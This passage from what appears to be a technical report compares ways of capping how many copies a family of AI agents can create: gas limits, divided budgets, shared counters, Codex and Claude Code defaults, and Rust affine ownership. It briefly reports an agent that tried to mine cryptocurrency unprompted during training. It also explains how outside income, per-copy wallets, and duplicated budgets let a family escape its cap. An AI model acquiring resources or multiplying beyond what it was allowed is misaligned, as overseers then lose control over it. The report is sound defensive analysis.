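A chain of calls must end because each call costs gas, a charge that EIP-150 raised from 40 to 700. Buterin estimated the practical maximum at about 340 calls. The later memory proposals repeat the calculation for a block of 30 million gas, with each call costing at least 114 gas. The maximum depth is then 792 calls ignoring the cost of earlier calls, or 528 including it. Without the 63/64 rule, the same gas would pay for a chain of more than 263,000 calls.

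The rule makes chains shorter, but it doesn't lower the cap on the total number of calls. Each caller can still spend the 64th it keeps after the call it made has finished, so total calls are limited only by W / c, which is 7,857 for 5.5 million gas at 700 per call.

Bitslog's *The Dark Side of Ethereum 1/64th CALL Gas Reduction* (2021) reports Buterin's further argument that one limit is better than two. It agrees, but doubts that this was the main reason for the change. The memory proposals raise a similar objection to a separate memory cap, because a caller could fill most of the memory before making a call, and the called contract could then crash even with plenty of gas.

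EIP-150 also dealt with a different weakness of work budgets: they limit only work that is priced correctly. In autumn 2016, attackers were flooding the network with operations that read data from disk, which took much longer than their gas prices reflected. Ethereum (2016) reported that users were struggling to get transactions into blocks and that machines were facing memory limits. Looking up the size of a contract's code cost 20 gas, so 5.5 million gas paid for 275,000 lookups. EIP-150 raised the price to 700 gas, which cut that number to 7,857.

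### Budgets with several dimensions

AI agents use several resources, and a single unit may not measure them all well. Ye and Tan therefore give each agent separate limits, which can cover tokens, calls to outside services, rounds of work, web searches, computing time and money. Their examples include 100,000 tokens, 50 calls, ten rounds and five dollars. The contract ends as soon as the agent reaches any one limit, even if it has barely used the other resources.

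The number of new agents is not among the listed resources, but limits on those resources can also limit that number. Suppose each new agent uses at least 4,000 tokens and one call. A budget of 100,000 tokens then allows at most 25 new agents, and a budget of 50 calls allows at most 50, so the cap is 25. In general, the cap is the smallest result of dividing each resource's limit by the minimum amount of that resource a new agent uses.

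With several limits, a child can also fail in more ways. A child with plenty of tokens but no calls left is in much the same position as the Ethereum victim. It is better off only if it can see every limit before it starts and can refuse work it can't finish.

Ye and Tan tested their limits on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. The agents tried each problem once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and prompts that showed how much they had used, and once with six rounds, no token limit and no usage information. They used an average of 3,461 tokens with the limits and 34,606 without. They solved 52.9% of the problems with the limits and 60% without, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of this size.

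The token limit probably contributed little to the 90% saving. The reported variance implies that no limited run used more than about 30,000 tokens, so none reached the 50,000-token limit. The saving more likely came from the lower number of rounds and the information in the prompts. The results without limits also varied enormously, which suggests that a few very long runs raised the average.

Strict limits can also stop useful work. In a test on 50 logic puzzles, agents given 30 seconds ran out of time on 26% of the puzzles and solved 70%. Agents given 90 seconds ran out of time on 10% and solved 86%, but they also had a setting that let them reason for longer.

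### Checking the sums before anything runs

A monitor that tracks resource use can act only after an agent has started. Talluri and colleagues add a *static check*, which runs before the system calls any model. The system first draws up a plan of all the agents it would start, with limits on each agent's rounds, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handovers. For every parent, the system adds the parent's own expected use to its children's budgets, and it rejects the plan if the total exceeds the parent's budget for any of the six. The check needs only one pass through the plan, so its running time grows in proportion to the plan's size.

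This check catches a parent that allocates more to its children than it has. It doesn't catch a child that uses more than it received, so the system still needs a monitor while the agents run. The proof that the family stays within the root's budget relies on both the check and the monitor.

The proof assumes that every tool uses a fixed, known amount of resources, that searches of the code always end within a fixed depth, and that an agent has finitely many options at each step. The first assumption is the weakest, because language models vary in how much they write.

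For variable resource use, Talluri and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee. Expected use stays within the budget, and a formula gives an upper limit on the probability of exceeding it by a given amount. In their example of 50 steps, each using at most 6,000 tokens, with a total budget of 100,000, the chance of using twice the budget is at most about 1 in 67,000. For a 10% overrun, the formula only limits the chance to below 90%. A system that needs a firm limit could reserve the maximum for every step, but that would mean setting aside 300,000 tokens for work expected to use 100,000.

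The published tests are not demanding enough to show how well the budgets hold. Talluri and colleagues ran five workflows, including two with deliberate failures, on a stand-in for a real programming benchmark, and all five finished. The workflows averaged about 6,000 tokens, while the standard budget for a single agent is 100,000.

The check also covers only the agents in the plan. If an agent decides halfway through to start another, the system has to deduct the new child's budget from what the parent has left, then check the totals again.

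### When money comes in from outside

All of these bounds assume that the family has only what the issuer gave it. If it receives I further units from outside, the equation becomes

H + U + cN = W + I

and the cap on births rises to (W + I) / c. A family that can keep earning therefore has no fixed cap. The accounts still balance after every birth, so a check that each parent correctly divides what it holds would find nothing wrong.

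*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) simulates such a family with and without income. The program runs on a rented server, shares freely licensed videos and holds its own Bitcoin. Every twelve hours it decides whether to extend its lease or pay for a child on another server. A server about to expire sends its remaining money to the richest one still running. Each child costs at least €98, the price of its first 30 days. The parent must have enough left for roughly 90 more days of its own rent.

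| | Without income | With income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money in the first server's wallet | €10,000 | about €1,000 |
| Births recorded | 33 | 268 |
| Deaths recorded | 33 | 190 |
| Duration | 153 days | 510 days |
| How it ended | the last server expired | the host computer crashed |

Without income, the money worked like a divided work budget. At €98 for 30 days, €10,000 pays for 3,061 days of server time, however the servers divide it. The money could have paid for at most 102 births, but parents had to keep reserves, which limited the fleet to 33 servers, including the first. All 33 started within 25 days.

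With income, the starting €1,000 would have covered about ten births. The fleet recorded 268 and spent €89,082 on servers.

This doesn't mean that such a fleet could find paying customers. Dogariu and Pouwelse supplied the income themselves and set it at ten times the rent, partly because about half the payments failed. They also stopped paying when 60 servers were running and resumed when the number fell below 40, so this switch limited the fleet's size. At the simulated prices, storage cost about ten times the commercial rate.

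The reserve a parent had to keep was also inherited, with some variation. While income flowed, servers with below-average reserve requirements had about 50% more children than the others, and they didn't die more often during the pauses. This suggests that a limit could loosen over the generations if copies inherit slightly different versions of it. The evidence is weak because it comes from one run with short pauses, and near the end, servers from the strictest third of the range were still about as common as those from the loosest third.

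Outside income lets a family grow if it exceeds costs, but only delays the family's end if it falls short. Qu and colleagues define an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue covers model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Any surplus can pay for new copies. In the server example, a copy that earns €196 a month can pay its own rent and start one child each month. If every child does the same, the fleet doubles monthly and grows from one server to 4,096 in a year.

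AI agents don't seem to be earning this reliably yet. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance jobs on which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the work, though newer agents may do better. They also cite a developer's report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Some developers are building agents to cover their running costs from their earnings. Bankless describes the Automaton, an open-source template for an agent that stops when its wallet is empty. Its creator, Sigil, presents it as self-replicating, but that describes its purpose and doesn't show that it can earn enough to keep running.

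An agent may also seek outside resources without being asked. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a research team affiliated with Alibaba found an agent trying to mine cryptocurrency during training without being prompted to. The team responded with tighter restrictions. Axios mentions no earnings, so the case is evidence that an agent tried to mine cryptocurrency, not that it supported itself.

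Qu and colleagues point out that a developer who shares one wallet with all the copies can stop them from reproducing by withdrawing the funds, but loses that control if each copy has its own wallet. They expect shared wallets to appear earlier, because developers will want a share of the profits.

A more direct remedy is to separate permission to reproduce from money. If every birth requires a credit that only the issuer can create and nobody can buy, a family with a large income can do more work but can't exceed its cap on births. This works only if companies that rent out servers also require the credit. In Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulated marketplace, any program with enough Bitcoin could rent a server.

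## One shared counter compared with a divided budget

A third design is a *shared counter*, a central tally of birth credits. The issuer, which alone can create credits, keeps them there instead of handing them out, and every copy must request one before starting a child.

The counter starts at B. When a copy asks to reproduce, the counter falls by one and the birth goes ahead, unless the counter is already at zero. Checking and subtracting must be a single step, or two copies could both claim the last unit. If C is the counter's value and N the number of births so far, then

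C + N = B

Since C can't be negative, births can't exceed B, which is the same cap as under a divided budget. Under a divided budget, though, a copy that has run out of its own credits can't reproduce even if its siblings hold hundreds. With a shared counter, any copy can start a child as long as fewer than B births have occurred, so the family tree can take any shape and no parent has to guess how many descendants each child will need.

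A shared counter can also limit how many copies exist at a time, as returned credits do, if it rises by one whenever a copy ends. Either kind of counter is easy to adjust. The issuer can stop all copying at once by setting the counter to zero, whereas credits already handed out remain usable until someone reaches each holder.

The drawback of a shared counter is that every copy must be able to reach it. If the counter fails, the system must either refuse all new copies until it recovers or allow them without limit. Some systems have no suitable place for a counter. A telephone call, for example, may pass through proxies belonging to several companies, which is a good reason for SIP to divide its Max-Breadth instead of counting branches centrally.

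### Limits in Codex and Claude Code

Coding agents suit a shared counter because the program that starts the helpers can also count them. In May 2026, OpenAI's Codex manual listed default limits of 1 for nesting depth and six for open agent threads, and OpenAI had changed neither by mid-June. The depth setting is a hop limit, so at 1 the root can start helpers but they can't start their own. The thread cap is enforced with a shared counter of the copies open at one time.

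Neither setting limits total births. Codex has an experimental tool that starts one worker for each row of a data file, so a file with 3,000 rows causes 3,000 births at depth 1, even if at most six workers are open at once. Each worker has a default time limit of 30 minutes, so their combined running time could reach 1,500 hours.

OpenAI advises users to keep the default depth unless they need helpers that delegate further. Raising the depth can turn a broad instruction to delegate into "repeated fan-out", and the thread cap doesn't remove the resulting cost.

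Anthropic changed the limits in its own coding tool, Claude Code, several times during 2026. On 10 June, the release note Anthropic's *v2.1.172* announced that subagents, its term for helpers, could start subagents of their own, up to five levels deep. The limit was there "to prevent runaway concurrent trees", as Anthropic (2026) put it in a weekly summary. According to rickhigh, in *Claude Code and Agent SDK Subagents*, the five levels are counted below the main agent. If every agent above the last level starts four subagents, the total is

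4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364

A depth limit alone was never going to prevent runaway trees.

Six weeks later, Anthropic added a shared counter. Version 2.1.217, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026) dates to 21 July, limited a session to 20 subagents running at once by default. According to the release notes, reproduced in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*, the limit was added "so one message can't fan out unbounded background agents". The same version turned nesting off by default and fixed an optional spending cap that had failed to stop background subagents. Once spending reaches that cap, Claude can't start more subagents and those running in the background stop (Anthropic, 2026).

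Claude Code also once had a lifetime cap of 200 subagents per session. Anthropic removed it in early August 2026 because long sessions were refusing new subagents, according to *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (Anthropic, 2026). The customer-support system had the same problem at its 1,001st request. A daily allowance, the remedy for that system, would also have let Anthropic keep a limit on new subagents.

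By late November, Anthropic's documentation gave default limits of three levels of subagents and 20 subagents running at once, with no limit on the total over a session. If each agent started four subagents, three levels would now produce 84 subagents in total.

At the deepest level, Claude Code removes the tool for starting subagents. When 20 are already running, a request for another fails with an error that includes an instruction not to retry. This is safer than making the request wait for a free place, because a parent normally waits for its children's reports. If requests waited too, parents could fill all 20 places while waiting for children that could never start.

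| Setting | Default | What it limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, maximum depth | 1 | generations |
| Codex, maximum threads | 6 | living copies |
| Codex, worker time limit | 30 minutes | running time of each worker in a data-file job |
| Claude Code, maximum depth | 3 | generations |
| Claude Code, concurrent subagents | 20 | living copies, with exceptions |
| Claude Code, spending cap | optional | money spent |

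The exceptions in the fifth row matter because a shared counter limits only the copies subject to it. When Claude resumes a finished subagent, the subagent takes up a place even if none is free. If 20 subagents finish, 20 more start and Claude then resumes the first 20, there are 40 running. Sessions in a mode called ultracode are exempt from the limit. Workflows, which Anthropic (2026) describes as coordinating tens to hundreds of agents, have separate limits.

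OpenClaw, another program for running agents, uses many small counters instead of one. Each agent may have five active children by default, and a nested agent's children don't count toward the root's limit. No agent has to check a central count, but the caps multiply. Two levels allow 5 + 25 = 30 descendants at once, and three allow 155. The totals can be higher if a parent ends before its children, because that frees its place for another agent with five children of its own.

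### Counting tokens and money centrally

A shared counter can measure work in addition to copies. Codex reportedly added a shared token budget in version 0.142.0, released on 22 June 2026. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* describes a budget that covers all the agents started from one session. Codex gives reminders as the budget runs low and aborts the current turn when it runs out. The same release reportedly added a setting that lets Codex start helpers on its own initiative. With that setting on, the user no longer decides how many helpers there are, so the shared budget matters more.

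The release date is uncertain. Vaughan's *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (2026) places the token budget in an August test release instead. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.142.0-alpha.2* (2026) supports the earlier date, listing budget tracking in a test version from 18 June. These are all third-party accounts. OpenAI's manual did not list the setting in mid-June, a few days before the reported release.

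According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (2026), Codex updates the token count when a response is complete. Suppose 1,000 tokens remain while six agents are each partway through a 10,000-token response. If they all finish, the session exceeds its budget by 59,000 tokens. A user can also fork a Codex conversation into a separate one, which starts with its own counter, as a new root does.

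Microsoft ran into a similar problem while building TokenOps, a system that limits what a family of agents spends. Two agents in separate processes were supposed to share a $2 budget, but each process kept its own count, so together they could spend $4 without failing a check. Microsoft fixed this with a single ledger that both agents read and update. TokenOps can also refuse a call before it runs if the most it could cost is more than what remains in the budget.

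The ledger works only if each call carries an identifier for its family. Microsoft points out that most gateways for model calls count by account key. Such a gateway cannot link a family's calls if the family uses several keys.

When the agents run in different processes, a strict check also requires a network request before every call. By default, TokenOps avoids this delay by reading a local copy of the count and updating the shared ledger just after the call. The local copies can be out of date, so if ten agents each see the same 50 cents remaining and each make a 50-cent call, they spend $5. For births, the strict check is usually worth the wait, because an agent starts a child far less often than it calls a model, and the child will probably run much longer than the check.

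In 27 trials, average spending per run was 79% lower with TokenOps than with no controls. TokenOps also moved agents to cheaper models, shortened their prompts and interrupted loops, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shared counter.

### When two branches can't communicate

A slow connection only delays a shared counter's answer, but a broken one forces a choice. Suppose a family has two branches, X and Y, and one unit left in the counter. The argument runs as follows:

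1. The remaining unit belongs to neither branch.
2. X and Y can't reach each other or the counter, though both know that one unit was left when the connection broke.
3. A branch can act only on what it knows, so it must behave the same way in any two situations that look the same to it.
4. Suppose only X needs to reproduce. One birth is within the cap, so a system that never refuses a harmless birth must let X go ahead.
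5. Suppose instead that only Y needs to reproduce. The system must let Y go ahead for the same reason.
6. Now suppose both need to reproduce. X can't distinguish this from the situation in step 4, and Y can't distinguish it from the one in step 5. Both go ahead, and one unit has paid for two births.

The system must therefore either risk exceeding the cap or refuse some harmless births. Zhu and Wang use a similar argument to show that a shared unit nobody owns can't remain spendable on every side of a broken connection.

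Deciding at random doesn't help. If X goes ahead with probability p and Y independently with probability q, both go ahead with probability p × q, which is zero only if one of them never does. Taking turns doesn't help either, because when Y's turn comes it still can't detect whether X has used the unit. A rule set before the connection breaks could allow X to use the unit and forbid Y from using it. That would be safe, but the unit would then belong to X instead of being shared.

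The same reasoning applies to any number of units. Suppose k remain, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be the most that each branch would spend before hearing from anyone else. Every branch might need its maximum at the same time, and none could tell that the others did too. The cap is safe only if

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ k

These maximums are a divided budget, even if the system's designers don't call them that. Several branches can keep reproducing while cut off, and together stay within the cap, only if each has its own allotment beforehand.

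A system can keep its tally on five machines and require agreement from three, so that it survives the loss of any two. But a branch that can reach only two of the five still has to stop.

How much this matters depends on whether stopping is acceptable. A Claude Code subagent that has lost contact with the program running it can't do much work anyway, so it loses little by also being unable to reproduce. Being unable to reproduce matters more for copies spread over many machines, each with its own work to continue.

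### Escrow and bounded counters

Databases had this problem long before AI agents did, and Zhu and Wang credit two earlier techniques for the solution. The Escrow Transactional Method lets several operations change the same number at once by reserving enough for each, so that together they can't push it past its limit. *Bounded counters* apply a similar idea to a database stored in several places. Each location, called a replica, holds some of the rights to lower the number and can use them without contacting the others.

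Suppose a theatre sells ten tickets through two replicas, A and B. A starts with six selling rights and B with four. The connection between them then breaks.

| Event | A's rights | Rights in transit | B's rights | Tickets sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| While cut off, A sells one ticket and B sells four | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B turns away its fifth customer | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
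| The connection returns, B asks for rights and A gives up three | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| B receives them | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| B sells one ticket | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The rights and the tickets sold add up to ten in every row. B can request rights from A but can't take them, because only A has an accurate count of how many it has left. A must also subtract the three rights before B adds them. If B added them first, the two replicas would briefly hold eight rights with only five tickets left.

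If A's message goes missing, three tickets can't be sold for a while, but the theatre doesn't oversell. A can safely resend the message if it contains a running total, such as "A has given B three rights so far", instead of an instruction to add three. B then records the same total however many times the message arrives.

If the tickets are births and the replicas are branches of a family, this is a divided budget whose branches can trade credits.

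### Stranded credit

B's fifth customer left without a ticket while A had five to sell. *Stranded credit* means rights that go unused in one place while another place has run out. It is the main drawback of dividing a budget in advance.

A divided budget can stop a branch while most of the family's credits are unused. Suppose 100 credits are split equally among ten branches. One branch turns out to need 40 births and the other nine need two each. A shared counter could allow all 58. With the divided budget, the busy branch stops after ten births and the others make 18, so the family makes only 28 and leaves 72 credits unused. Someone looking only at the total might not realise that any branch had run out.

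A system can reduce the waste by handing out credits in small batches. For example, suppose 20 branches share a pool of 1,000 credits. A branch requests a batch only when it has no credits and needs to reproduce, and it spends one credit immediately.

| Credits per lot | Requests to hand out the whole pool | Most births a cut-off branch can make from what it has left | Most credits stranded in the other 19 branches when the pool is empty |
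| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 200 | 4 | 76 |
| 20 | 50 | 19 | 361 |
| 50 | 20 | 49 | 931 |

Lots of one make the pool a shared counter, and lots of 50 can divide the whole budget equally in a single round. Larger lots let a branch work alone for longer but can strand more credits. The right size depends on how often connections fail and how unevenly the branches reproduce. If connections are reliable, lots of five cut requests by four fifths compared with lots of one and risk stranding less than 8% of the budget.

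Dividing a budget can strand credits, but it also protects them from other branches. A branch stuck in a loop can use up an entire shared pool, but it can't spend credits assigned to other branches. A system can keep some of this protection by giving each branch a small allotment and holding the rest in a pool. With 100 credits and ten branches, each could receive four, leaving 60 for any branch that needs more. The busy branch in the earlier example would then get all 40 of its births. If it went into a loop instead, it could use up the pool, but the others would still have four credits each. In October 2026, Anthropic added a comparable mix to its gateway for organisations, with a monthly budget that members of a group share on top of each member's own limit.

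Moving credits between branches after the budget has been divided is harder than drawing them from a shared pool. The branches must be in contact, the current holder must give up the credits before the other branch receives them, and both need records that survive a crash. The system also needs a way to determine how many credits a branch can spare. An idle branch may be about to start work, and if it gives away all its credits, it will soon have to request some back.

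A branch that doesn't answer can't return its unused credits. It may have ended, or it may have lost its connection but still be running normally and using its credits. If the issuer assumes that it has ended and gives the same credits to another branch, both may spend them. Unless the issuer can establish that the silent branch will never use the credits, the only safe choice is not to reissue them.

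## What happens when a budget is copied instead of divided

Reissuing a silent branch's credits can leave two copies holding the same credit. This can also happen when every connection works, because copying a program normally copies its variables, including the one that stores its remaining credits.

On Linux, a program copies itself by calling `fork`. According to Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, the child starts with the same memory contents as its parent, and later changes made by one don't affect the other. Suppose a program with 20 credits runs these two lines:

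```
credits = credits - 1
fork()
```

There are now two programs with 19 credits each. Creating the copy used some of the parent's credits, but both programs have the full remainder. This duplication is unintentional, and a copy that deliberately duplicates its credits is a separate problem.

### From 20 credits to a million copies

Let T(n) be the largest family that can grow from one copy with n credits, counting that copy itself. A copy with no credits can't reproduce, so T(0) = 1. A copy with n credits spends one on a birth, which leaves two copies with n − 1 credits each. Each of these can grow a family of T(n − 1), so

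T(n) = 2T(n − 1)

If parents copy their remaining credits to their offspring instead of dividing them, each extra credit doubles the total number of copies, so T(n) = 2^n. If they divide the credits correctly, n credits allow only n births, for a total of n + 1 copies including the original.

| Credits at the start | Copies if parents divide the remainder | Copies if parent and child both keep it |
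| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

A copied budget becomes a per-copy counter. It still limits each copy to n children and the family to a depth of n generations, so it is stricter than a hop limit, which doesn't limit the number of children. But it no longer keeps the total near n. With four credits, the family has one copy at depth 0, then four, six, four and one at the next depths, for a total of 16. Sixteen kept credits produce the same tree under halving, so copying the budget in effect turns n credits into 2^n.

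A simple test can easily miss this. With one credit, both columns of the table give two copies. With 20 credits, a root whose children never reproduce can't make more than 20 of them, whether or not the division works. The family exceeds its cap only when the children use their credits.

Copying the budget once by accident does much less damage than copying it at every birth. If the fault occurs only at the first birth, the root and its child each have the remaining 19 credits, and the family makes 1 + 19 + 19 = 39 births.

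The order of the two steps also matters. If the program calls `fork` first and only the parent then subtracts a credit, the child starts with n credits instead of n − 1. The equation becomes T(n) = T(n − 1) + T(n), which has no finite solution. A root with one credit can start a child with one credit, which can do the same, and so on forever.

A correct program uses the fact that `fork` returns zero in the child and a different number in the parent. If the program has at least one credit, each side can calculate its own share from the old balance:

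```
share = (credits - 1) / 2, rounded down
if fork() == 0:
    credits = share                  # child
else:
    credits = credits - 1 - share    # parent
```

A parent with twenty credits spends one, gives nine to the child and keeps ten. If `fork` fails, no child exists, but the parent still loses the credits it gave up. That wastes some of the budget but can't break the cap, because the total has only fallen.

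### Limits and snapshots that duplicate themselves

Linux lets an administrator limit the processor time a program may use, and each child process receives the full limit. Arch Linux's manual describes this as a limit on one process. Each process inherits its parent's limits, as GNU's *Limiting Resource Usage* explains, but `fork` resets the child's count of time used to zero. A program that has used 59 seconds of a 60-second limit can therefore start a child with a fresh 60, whereas copying the remaining time would give the child only one second. The total time used by a program and its descendants has no bound under this limit. Linux can separately limit the number of processes each user runs.

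Linux can also make duplication fail safely. Since 2017, a program has been able to mark part of its memory so that the child's copy contains only zeros. If the credits are stored there, a child starts with none and can't reproduce until its parent sends it some. If a programmer forgets to divide the budget, the child can't reproduce, which is much easier to notice than a million extra copies.

Cloud companies face the same problem with whole machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and its operator can save its memory to disk and start any number of clones from that snapshot. Amazon wanted to do this for a service that runs customers' code on demand, according to *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021), because preparing a new machine could take up to a minute, while restoring a snapshot could take as little as four milliseconds. But every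 clone also gets a copy of data that the programmer assumed was unique, such as request identifiers and the starting point for generating random numbers.

Brooker and colleagues were concerned with identifiers and secret keys, but credits have to be unique too. If a snapshot contains ten credits, 50 clones have 500 between them. One remedy they describe is to wipe marked memory when the machine is suspended, before anything can clone it. For a budget, this means the original machine also resumes with no credits, so something outside the machine has to hold the budget and hand out new shares.

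Another remedy is a generation number that changes when somebody clones the machine. A program could store this number with its budget and refuse to spend if the stored number no longer matches the machine's current one. Microsoft's version changes after a restore or a clone, but not after a reboot or a move to different hardware, which suits a budget because a budget should survive a move. However, the number can't be used to decide which of several clones should keep the credits.

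### Two tasks reading one balance

Duplication can also happen without a copied variable, if two tasks use the same balance at the same time. Suppose one credit is left:

| Step | Task X | Task Y | Stored balance | Births |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | reads 1 | | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | | reads 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | starts a child, writes 0 | | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | | starts a child, writes 0 | 0 | 2 |

Programmers call this a *race*, because the result depends on which step happens first. If Y had read the balance after step 3, it would have found zero and stopped. An auditor who checks only the final balance would find nothing wrong.

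Repeated race conditions on a shared balance can produce as many copies as duplicating the variable. Suppose a family shares a balance of 20, and in each round every living copy reads the balance before any of them writes to it. They all read 20 and write 19, then all read 19 and write 18. The family doubles each time the balance falls by one, so it again reaches 1,048,576 copies.

The damage is smaller if every subtraction is recorded and copies only risk acting on an out-of-date balance. Suppose 19 births have left 20 copies and one credit. All 20 copies check the balance before any of them subtracts from it, so all 20 find one credit and reproduce. Each then subtracts one, which takes the balance to −19, and the family stops after 39 births instead of 20.

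Agents that keep separate counts of one budget, like the two that shared Microsoft's $2, can overspend similarly. *Global Coherence* (2026) points out that more checking between such agents wouldn't help, because no agent has the total.

### Khan's catalogue of overruns

These faults occur in real software. Khan collected public reports of AI agents overspending and counted 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026, across 21 agent frameworks and related projects. In the most expensive incident, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Many of the fixes took maintainers only a day or two, but Khan found no case where anyone caught the problem before a user paid for it.

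The projects came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. Each had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and either offered a budget setting or had a report about runaway costs. Khan searched their bug reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and found 167 candidates. Khan kept an entry in the catalogue if it reported a loss or an increase in tokens, described a specific cause, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem.

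This left 110 entries: 63 confirmed incidents, 28 gaps that maintainers had acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and five borderline cases.

A second person independently labelled the entries as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments or feature requests. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, a kappa of 0.837, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement doesn't directly confirm the figure of 63, which comes from a separate grouping. Khan says nobody can recover that grouping by filtering on the labels. The two bug labels cover 82 entries.

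Khan also sorted the 110 entries by cause. Eleven of them, from six frameworks, involve "delegation fan-out", where an agent shares work among several others and their spending creates race conditions. Khan calls this the most common failure in the catalogue, but counts 27 entries for retry loops. The 11 are drawn from all 110 entries, so some may not be confirmed incidents.

The number is uncertain in any case. Khan reports a kappa of only 0.44 for the eight causes, partly because retry loops and fan-outs are hard to tell apart. A few sentences later, Khan contradicts this by saying that no second rater checked the causes.

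The catalogue shows that the same kinds of failure have turned up in many independently developed projects, but not how often overruns happen. Khan looked for projects with signs of budget trouble and then searched them for failures, so a high number of failures was almost guaranteed. The catalogue also has no count of the sessions that stayed within budget, and it leaves out closed products and incidents that nobody reported publicly.

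As a partial check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget problems and found qualifying reports in 12 of them. This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to the original 21. But only one person coded these reports, and many of the judgements rest on a title and first comment. Even without these flaws, the check would measure the share of projects with at least one report, not the share of sessions that overspend.

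### A value that can move but not be copied

The usual remedy for a race is a *lock*, which lets only one task at a time check and change the balance. It works only if the programmer uses it everywhere the code checks or changes the balance. Khan's alternative is the Rust compiler's rule against using a value twice, known as *affine ownership*, which lets a program hand a value over but not duplicate it.

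Ordinary numbers in Rust can be copied freely, so Khan wraps the balance in a type called `Budget` that has no copy operation. In simplified form, an agent with 20 credits could give nine of them to a helper like this:

```
let (mine, childs) = budget.split(9)?;
start_helper(childs);

start_helper(childs);   // error: childs has already moved
start_helper(budget);   // error: split has used up budget
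```

The two new values are worth 11 and 9. Passing `childs` to the first helper moves it there, so the parent can't pass it to a second. Calling `budget.clone()` to get around this won't compile, because `Budget` has no `clone` method. The program that turned 20 credits into a million copies relied on the parent keeping the credits it gave away, and an ordinary Rust program can't do that with a `Budget`.

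A system that prevents budgets from being copied can still get the arithmetic wrong. *Concordat* (2026), a system for structuring sessions between AI agents, subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's budget when the parent hands over work. One early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 10 credits could give its child −5 and end up with 15. The two balances still added up to 10, but the child's negative balance didn't stop the parent from spending all 15. The next version fixed this. Khan stores budgets as a type of number that can't be negative, which prevents the mistake.

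### The race experiment

Khan tested the race by having three helpers each make one call to a language model at the same time. The budget was 0.06 cents and each call actually cost 0.023 cents, so the budget covered two calls but not three.

In the unsafe version, written in Python, each helper checked the shared budget, called the model and then recorded the cost. While one helper waited for its reply, Python let the next one run, which read the same untouched budget. All three made their calls and spent 69 units. The careful versions set aside an estimated 31 units before each call.

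| Version | Budget | Calls allowed | Units spent | Runs over budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python, shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

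The paper's abstract counts three careful alternatives, though the results list four, two of which use the same method with different budgets.

The contrast between 30 overruns and none is weaker evidence than it looks. Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer each time and acknowledges that the 30 runs are close to one result repeated. The unsafe version overspends only when the budget is below 69 units. With 100 units it would have stayed within budget too, so the fourth row doesn't show that splitting the budget prevented overspending.

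In the third row, each helper received 20 units but had to set aside 31, so the program refused all three calls and stayed within budget by doing no work. This is another case of stranded credit, since 60 units could have been enough for two calls. In the last row, Khan used a much shorter prompt and each call used one unit, so even three calls would have stayed far below 60. Only the locked Python version did some work and stayed within a budget that the unsafe version would have exceeded.

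A separate test that made no calls provides better evidence for affine ownership. Khan translated the unsafe pattern into Rust in three ways: giving two helpers the same budget, cloning the budget, and using the parent's budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three. A lock can prevent the same overspending, but a program that omits the lock still runs, and it may work correctly until several helpers spend at once.

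Khan also tried the library in Rig, an existing Rust framework for agents. Four agents shared a budget of five cents and spent four cents. They drew on a shared pool, and affine ownership applied only to the amount each agent reserved from it. An agent could therefore use whatever remained in the pool but could not spend its reservation twice. This was a single deployment with one workload, but it suggests that affine ownership works with a shared counter as well as with a divided budget.

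### Where the guarantee stops

With a single agent, affine ownership made no measurable difference. A four-line Python counter with the same cost estimates also stayed within budget in all 30 runs. Race conditions could not occur because no other agent shared the budget.

Cost estimates can tie up much of the budget, a problem that doesn't arise when a budget counts only births. Khan's default method set aside roughly four to six times what calls cost. The average was 6.2 times but the median was only 2.5, so a minority of calls with very high estimates pulled the average up. An adaptive method lowered the median to 2.1. Using the provider's own token counts gave estimates within about 10% of the cost, but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call.

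The guarantee also covers only source code within one program. Khan hasn't proved that the compiled program keeps the same properties, though none of the tests found a violation. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" to bypass some of the compiler's checks. Khan's library forbids this in its own code, but a typical agent project relies on more than 100 other packages, any of which could contain unsafe code that forges a budget. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust, so most existing agents would need a different safeguard.

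Cloning a virtual machine gives each clone a valid `Budget`. The compiler cannot prevent this, because no line of the program duplicates the budget. Sending a budget to another computer raises a similar problem, because sending data normally leaves the original in place. Zhu and Wang therefore treat a transfer between agents as a single recorded operation that removes credits from the parent's account and creates a new holding for the child.

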